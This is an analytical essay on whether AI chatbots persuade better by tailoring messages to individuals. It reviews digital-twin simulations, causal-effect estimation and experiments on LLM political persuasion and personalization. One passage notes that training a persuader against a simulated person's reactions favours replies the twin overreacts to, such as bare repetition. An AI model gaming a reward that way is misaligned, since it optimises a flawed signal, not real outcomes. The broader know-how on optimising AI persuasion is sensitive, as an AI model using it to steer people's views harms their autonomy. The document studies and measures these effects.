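A model might do better if it knew more about the person. Researchers call a simulation based on one person's answers a digital twin. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that a collection of twins, each based on more than 500 answers from one person, predicted further answers with 71.7 percent accuracy on average. That is about 88 percent of the accuracy of predictions based on people's own earlier answers, which implies that people repeated an answer about 82 percent of the time. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects the researchers examined.

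Twins can be accurate without reflecting how people differ. If 70 percent of people answer yes to each question, twins that always answer yes are right 70 percent of the time, but Ana's twin gives the same answers as Ben's. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measured whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers. The correlation was modest, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. It was weaker for simulations based on less detailed personal information.

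Telling an ordinary chat model to play a particular person may not help it predict what that person will do. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a benchmark on which adding a persona did not improve predictions of individual behavior. The later stages of training, which turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant, made models less like people. These results are a concern for simulated persuadees, because many are chat models with a persona.

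### The answer nobody can check

Even if a twin had always been right about Ana, we still could not observe what she would have answered without the conversation. Suppose two twins both answer 55 after the conversation, as she did. Without the conversation, one answers 50 and the other 40, so they imply effects of 5 and 15 points. Nothing Ana said can show which twin is right, because she never gave the answer on which they differ. A good record on other questions is a reason to trust a twin, but it doesn't test the twin's answer without the conversation.

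Researchers can test many twins together against a randomized experiment. If the twins' average outcome without the conversation matches the control group's, and their average outcome with it matches the treated group's, the twins have the average effect right. The same test works within groups of people who share recorded traits. But each twin also links one person's Y(0) to that person's Y(1), and no experiment can check that link. In the earlier yes-or-no example, a set of twins with 10 converts per 100 people and a set with 50 could both pass.

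A twin can still be useful in training on real conversations. It can predict Ana's final rating before the chatbot replies, and an algorithm can use that prediction as a baseline. A bad prediction would then only make the scores noisier.

Using the twin's reactions as the reward is riskier, because training then favors any reply that moves the twin, including replies to which it overreacts, such as bare repetition. A twin that predicts people's reactions to ordinary messages well may therefore become less accurate as training makes the messages less ordinary. Engineers could detect this by comparing the trained persuader with a control condition in a randomized experiment on real people. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Cheng and You have run such an experiment.

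## Can a system learn which message works on whom?

A system can tailor its messages without knowing how any of them would affect Ana herself. It needs only conditional average effects, which describe how far each message moves, on average, people who share her recorded traits. Randomized experiments can estimate these effects if they include enough people.

Let τ_a(x) be the average effect of message a on people with traits x, compared with no persuasive message. With tailoring, the system sends each group the message that has the largest τ_a(x). Without tailoring, the best it can do is send everyone the message with the highest overall average. The difference is

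gain from tailoring = E[max over a of τ_a(x)] − max over a of E[τ_a(x)]

where E averages over everyone and "max over a" picks the best message. The table shows two invented cases, each with two groups of equal size.

| | A moves groups 1 and 2 by | B moves groups 1 and 2 by | Best single message | Best message for each group | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 10 and 8 | 8 and 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
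| Case 2 | 10 and 12 | 8 and 10 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

In case 2, group 2 moves 2 points further than group 1 whichever message they get, but message A works better for both groups, so the system has nothing to tailor. A trait is useful for tailoring only if it changes which message works best. Knowing who is easier to persuade helps a campaign decide whom to contact, but not which message to send them.

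The gain from tailoring also shrinks when one message is better on average. Suppose A's lead over B follows a bell curve across groups, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the two messages are equally good on average, perfect tailoring gains 0.8 points. If A is 2 points better on average, the gain falls to less than 0.2 points, because B is better for only 16 percent of groups.

The formula assumes every τ_a(x) is known. A real system has to estimate them, and it persuades less when its errors lead it to pick the worse message. In case 1, a system that picks the better message for three quarters of people averages 9.5 points, but one that does so for a quarter averages 8.5, which is worse than not tailoring.

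Knowing individual effects could in principle allow a larger gain. Suppose that A moves half of group 1 by 20 points and the other half by 0, while B moves the first half by 0 and the second by 16. The group's averages are still 10 and 8. Someone who knew the individual effects could average 18 points by sending each half its better message, but a system that can't tell the halves apart can do no better than 10. If researchers found a trait that separates the halves, the averages conditional on that trait would reveal the difference.

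### Estimating the effects

The simplest method fits a separate model for each message, which predicts final ratings from the traits of people who received that message. To choose between A and B for Ana, the system enters her traits into both models and picks the message with the higher predicted rating. This choice doesn't require a control group, because her missing Y(0) is the same whichever message she gets. However, starting attitudes affect final ratings far more than messages do. The models may predict 55.3 after A and 54.6 after B, with errors larger than the 0.7 difference.

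A causal forest searches directly for differences in effects. It divides people into groups by their traits, such as people under 40 who follow politics, and looks for the divisions that make A's lead over B vary most between groups. It uses one part of the sample to form the groups and another to estimate the effects, so the luck that made a group stand out doesn't bias its estimate. It repeats this on many random subsamples and averages the results.

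Researchers who look for the best message in each group can easily mistake noise for a pattern. Suppose that eight strategies work equally well on everyone, and that researchers try each one on 200 people in each of ten groups. If the noise in the ratings has a standard deviation of 15 points, the best-looking strategy in each group will seem about 1.5 points better than average. When all the groups are combined, the best-looking strategy will seem only about 0.5 points better. Tailoring the strategy to each group therefore appears to gain about one point, although the true gain is zero.

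Researchers can avoid this error by testing the targeting rule on people whose data did not help create it. If these people received their messages at random, some will have received the one the rule would have chosen for them. The average rating from that group estimates how well the rule would do, and researchers can compare it with the average for the best single message in the same held-out data.

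*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used a similar test to find the best system for everyone. An algorithm predicted which combinations of model, training, strategy and personal data would be most persuasive. For each part of the data it ranked, it used only conversations from outside that part. The 500 conversations it ranked highest had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2. These people were easier to persuade, but the combinations that did best overall also did well with them, which looks more like case 2 than case 1.

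### Why interactions need large samples

An interaction is a difference between differences. Suppose message A beats message B by 2.5 points among younger people and 1.5 points among older people. If the two groups are the same size, the main effect is 2 points and the interaction is 1 point.

If n people take part, half of them get each message, and ratings have noise σ, the standard error of the main effect is

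2σ/√n

To estimate the interaction, researchers first estimate A's lead separately in each half of the sample. Halving the sample multiplies the standard error by √2. Subtracting one of these estimates from the other multiplies it by √2 again, which gives

√2 × √2 × 2σ/√n = 4σ/√n

The interaction is half as large as the main effect and its standard error is twice as large, so the ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting the interaction as reliably as the main effect takes 4², or 16, times as many people. If the noise has a standard deviation of 15 points, a study needs about 1,800 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 2-point main effect, and about 28,000 for the same chance of detecting the 1-point interaction.

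That interaction would be useless for tailoring anyway, because A is ahead in both groups. With two equal groups, the better message differs between them only if the interaction is more than twice the main effect. A study large enough to detect the main effect can also detect an interaction of that size. Ordinary experiments can therefore find the large reversals that would make tailoring valuable, if researchers know which trait to examine. If they search through dozens of traits, some will seem to matter by chance.

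Even a large interaction yields only a modest gain from tailoring. In case 1, A leads by 2 points in one group and trails by 2 in the other, so the interaction is 4 points, but tailoring gains only 1 point.

### People like Ana

A story that moves people like Ana by 10 points on average might move Ana by 30 points, or by 10 points in the opposite direction. More participants would make the estimate of the average more precise. But more data would not remove the variation among people with the same traits, as Melnychuk, Feuerriegel and van der Schaar (2024) explain in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect*.

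Melnychuk and colleagues developed a way to estimate, for each set of traits, the smallest and largest share of people who could have gained. If final ratings among people like Ana have a standard deviation of 15 points, instead of the 25 assumed earlier for everyone, an average effect of 10 points means that at least 26 percent of them gained, up from 16 percent. Up to 74 percent might still have moved the other way.

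Recording more traits can narrow these limits if the traits make ratings more predictable, but fewer people will then match Ana on all of them. Ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. With that many combinations, an estimate for Ana's depends mostly on people who share some but not all of her traits.

A campaign can still benefit. If stories work better than statistics on people like Ana, sending them stories raises the group's average rating, even if Ana would have responded better to a statistic.

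### Letting a language model guess

In most tests of AI tailoring, researchers gave a language model someone's profile and had it predict what would persuade them, without first estimating how each message's effect varied with people's traits. Tests of AI tailoring of any kind were rare until recently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalization.

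Tappin and colleagues took a more systematic approach in 2023, testing messages in advance and using machine learning to find which ones worked better on which groups. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports that this gave targeting a significant advantage, but that the advantage depended on the issue. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study among those that cast doubt on customized messages. An advantage that appears only on some issues can be used as evidence for or against targeting.

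Hackenburg and Margetts ran an experiment with 8,587 Americans and four political issues. GPT-4 wrote a message of about 200 words for each person in the treatment groups. Some messages were generic, some used between one and nine of the reader's real attributes, and others used false attributes. The table shows the messages' effects compared with a control group that read no message.

| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Falsely tailored |
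|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, tailored messages did slightly worse than generic ones, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23). On China and NATO, they did significantly worse. Each additional attribute used for tailoring added an estimated 0.13 points (p = 0.20). This result is consistent with a gain of up to about 2.6 points from using nine attributes instead of one, but also with a small loss.

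Tailored messages beat falsely tailored ones by 1.7 points but did 1.4 points worse than generic ones. An experiment without generic messages could therefore make tailoring look useful even if a generic message would have worked better.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) similarly found that donation appeals personalized incorrectly for the recipient consistently raised less than generic ones. Correctly personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in one of its studies but not in the other.

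The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected to drawing strong conclusions from the GPT-4 experiment. According to *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they argued that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and that simple demographic facts were a poor substitute for the psychological traits used in their own research. Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point. They replied to the second that traits such as party, race and age strongly influence political attitudes and how people receive messages, and that campaigns actually have access to this information.

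That answer is convincing about what campaigns can do, but less so about what tailoring could achieve. A person's party may predict their opinion very well, and so help to predict Y(0), without predicting whether a story or a statistic will move them further. Party helps to choose a message only if it also predicts that difference.

Some evidence supports psychological tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested 33 messages matched to people's psychological profiles or other characteristics. The effect was in the expected direction for 30 and significant for 20. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found small but consistent benefits in four studies of political advertisements matched to personality. They calculated that better matching would persuade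 2,490 more people per 100,000.

The calculation counts people as persuaded if they rate an advertisement above the midpoint of a scale of perceived persuasiveness. People can find a message persuasive without changing their minds, so the number who would change their minds may be far from 2,490. Hackenburg and Margetts defend their experiment by noting that it measured attitudes directly, unlike several of the studies that Teeny and Matz cite.

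Argyle and colleagues also measured attitudes in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school teaching with 1,819. Some participants read a generic message from GPT-4, and others read one tailored to their background and views. Most treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored messages were not clearly better. With only about 320 people per message type in each experiment, the study could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. It rules out a large advantage for that kind of tailoring but would probably not have detected a half-point advantage.

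### What the 81 percent compares

A widely cited figure from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these weak results. In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person online. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. The odds of greater agreement were 81.2 percent higher with GPT-4 that had personal data than with humans who had none, so both the persuader and the information differ in this comparison.

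| Opponent | Personal data | Odds of greater agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | Reference | |
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Comparing the two GPT-4 rows isolates the effect of tailoring. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, or 49 percent higher odds. The original paper reported a significant difference (p = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues later corrected a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026). The correction gives an estimate of 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent (p = 0.07). They now write that this comparison alone can't conclusively establish a benefit from personalization.

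An increase of 48.7 percent in the odds would mean that a tailored debate is more persuasive than an untailored one about 60 percent of the time, leaving out ties. That would be a substantial benefit, but the interval runs from 49 to 69 percent, which includes 50 percent, the value for no benefit.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) nevertheless treated the 81.2 percent figure as the effect of tailoring when they calculated how many participants they needed for *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. The same calculation with 48.7 percent would require more than twice as many.

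### The largest test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides by far the most precise estimate, from about 92,000 persuasive conversations. The first experiment gave the chatbot the person's starting attitude and their written reasons for it. The later experiments also used details such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. Some models learned from past conversations that included this information, and some chose replies using a reward model that took it into account.

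The effect was 8.5 points without tailoring, and personal data increased it by 0.43 points on average (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64). The next table combines the study's separate estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

| Experiment | Reward model chose replies | Gain from personal data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 0.36 | 0.07 to 0.66 |
| Second | No | 0.11 | −0.38 to 0.60 |
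| Second | Yes | 0.89 | 0.33 to 1.46 |
| Third | No | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| Third | Yes | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |

The second experiment suggests that personal data help mainly when a reward model uses them, but the third suggests the opposite. The 11 estimates behind the table range from −0.20 to +0.94 points. They vary about as much as they would by chance if the true gain were the same everywhere, so the study provides no good evidence that the more elaborate methods worked better.

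A gain of 0.43 points corresponds to roughly 4 or 5 percent higher odds of greater agreement. This is within the interval from the debate experiment, which was too small to distinguish a tiny benefit from a very large one, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Changes that applied to everyone had larger effects. Asking models to emphasize facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with the simplest instruction, and a newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one. An instruction that described several strategies and let the model choose between them as it went along added only 1.37 points, less than always emphasizing facts.

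### Do people respond alike?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* interprets its small gain from tailoring as support for theories in which people respond to messages in similar ways. If the same message is best for nearly everyone, even perfect tailoring gains little. This fits Coppock's finding that political information affects different people similarly. Argyle and colleagues also found that people with different starting views sometimes moved by different amounts, but the same type of message generally moved them most.

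Research on listeners' traits points in the same direction. Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with human persuaders and tested whether each of 14 listener traits changed the chatbots' advantage over them. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that two did.

| Trait | AI's lead at the 25th percentile | AI's lead at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agreement with the AI's side | 8.7 points | 3.7 points |
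| Knowledge of the issue | 7.0 points | 5.4 points |

The difference by starting attitude may exist partly because people who already agree have less room to move. The AI was more persuasive than humans at both ends of both scales, so neither trait identifies people whom a campaign should leave to a human. The other 12 traits may have effects too small for the study to detect. The tests also compared AI with humans, so a trait that made no difference to that comparison could still affect which of two AI messages works better.

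People may be less alike outside the groups that researchers usually study. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The results differed significantly between countries and between public policy, finance and health. These differences alone don't show that tailoring would help, since people in one country may be easier to persuade with any message.

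Opposite effects can also average to zero. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect on voter mobilization but had different effects in particular subgroups. The experiment concerned turnout rather than attitudes, but a message could likewise persuade one group and repel another.

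### Or were the tests too weak?

Tailoring may also have gained little because the tailored messages barely differed from the generic ones. When Argyle and colleagues had a language model summarize each message's main argument, the summaries of tailored and generic messages largely overlapped, so tailoring had mostly changed the presentation. Salvi and colleagues found no apparent difference in GPT-4's writing style between debates where it had personal data and debates where it didn't. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than generic ones to be judged most persuasive to someone somewhat similar to the reader.

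Two nearly identical messages can't have very different effects, however much people vary. These experiments therefore measure how well particular models used a profile, not how much a perfect choice of message could achieve. Most of the models are now several generations old. A newer one might make better guesses, but its generic messages might also be better, which would leave less to gain from tailoring.

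Another problem is that a chatbot without a profile still gets information about the person from the conversation. If Ana's first message is that she worries about the policy's cost, the chatbot can address that worry whether or not it has been told her age. In the first experiment of the 2025 study, the tailored chatbots were given people's starting attitudes and reasons, which people tend to reveal when they start arguing. The 0.43 points may therefore be the value of having this information in advance, not the full value of adapting to a person.

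The study also found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a fixed message it wrote, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. Some of this difference may come from the model adapting to the person's replies, but conversations also contain more arguments and hold people's attention for longer. Adaptation played no part in Hackenburg and Margetts's finding of no benefit, because their participants read a single message that could not respond to them.

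Researchers could measure adaptation more directly by having a chatbot converse normally with half of the participants in an experiment. Each person in the other half would receive the chatbot's messages to someone else who started with the same attitude, lightly edited so that they made sense. Both groups would get about the same arguments and amount of text, but only the first would get replies to its own concerns. The edited messages might seem evasive, which would make adaptation look more valuable than it is.

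The size of the gain can't settle which explanation is right. Suppose that two approaches are equally good on average, that one's lead over the other varies between people with a standard deviation of s points, and that the system's predictions of this lead have a correlation of ρ with the truth. If both follow bell curves,

gain from tailoring ≈ 0.4 × ρ × s

A gain of 0.43 points could mean that people differ by about 1.1 points and the system predicts the differences perfectly, or that they differ by 4.3 points and the predictions have a correlation of only 0.25 with the actual differences.

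Based on these experiments, a system is unlikely to gain much from demographic profiles, at least with the methods tested so far. The evidence that different people respond similarly to a message is strongest for traits that researchers have recorded and for messages built on facts and arguments. It is much weaker for traits that surveys haven't measured.

### An assistant that remembers

A personal assistant with a long memory could have far more information about Ana than any of these chatbots had. Months of conversation might reveal her worries, her sense of humor and the sources she trusts. The assistant could treat this information as a long list of traits and learn from other people who resemble her, or it could learn from how Ana herself responded to different approaches in the past.

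Learning from Ana alone is slow because every rating is noisy. Suppose stories and statistics work equally well on average, but the difference between them varies from person to person with a standard deviation of s. The assistant tries each approach equally often, in random order and on different issues, and each rating has 15 points of noise. It then uses whichever approach has worked better on Ana. The table shows the average gain from this choice across many users.

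| Past conversations with ratings | Gain if s = 1 | Gain if s = 2 | Gain if s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

If people differ by only 1 point, even 1,000 conversations produce almost no gain, but if they differ by 4 points, 100 conversations achieve most of the possible gain. The value of memory therefore depends mainly on how consistently the same person responds better to one approach than to another, which one-off experiments have barely measured.

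The table is optimistic because it ignores the problems of testing one person repeatedly, such as one conversation affecting the next. It also assumes that Ana rates her attitude each time. Ordinary users don't do this, so the assistant would have to judge their reactions from what they write, which is a biased measure of persuasion because people may write "good point" just to be polite. Pooling data from many users would speed up learning, but the assistant would again be relying on people who resemble Ana.

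Memory could also increase persuasion without improving the choice of message. Ana may trust an assistant that has given her good advice for a year, and the assistant can return to a subject many times. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so the effects of repeated conversations might add up. Argyle and colleagues note that repeated contact might produce different results from the single short exposure they tested.

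To separate memory from repetition, researchers could randomly assign half of an assistant's users to a version that remembers them and half to a version that starts afresh each time. Both groups would have the same number of conversations over several months, then one persuasive conversation on a new issue. With noise of 15 points, researchers would need about 7,000 users for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point difference. That difference would reflect both better tailoring and any extra trust that memory creates. Researchers could partly separate the two by adding a third group whose assistant remembers them throughout but can't use that memory to write its arguments in the final conversation.
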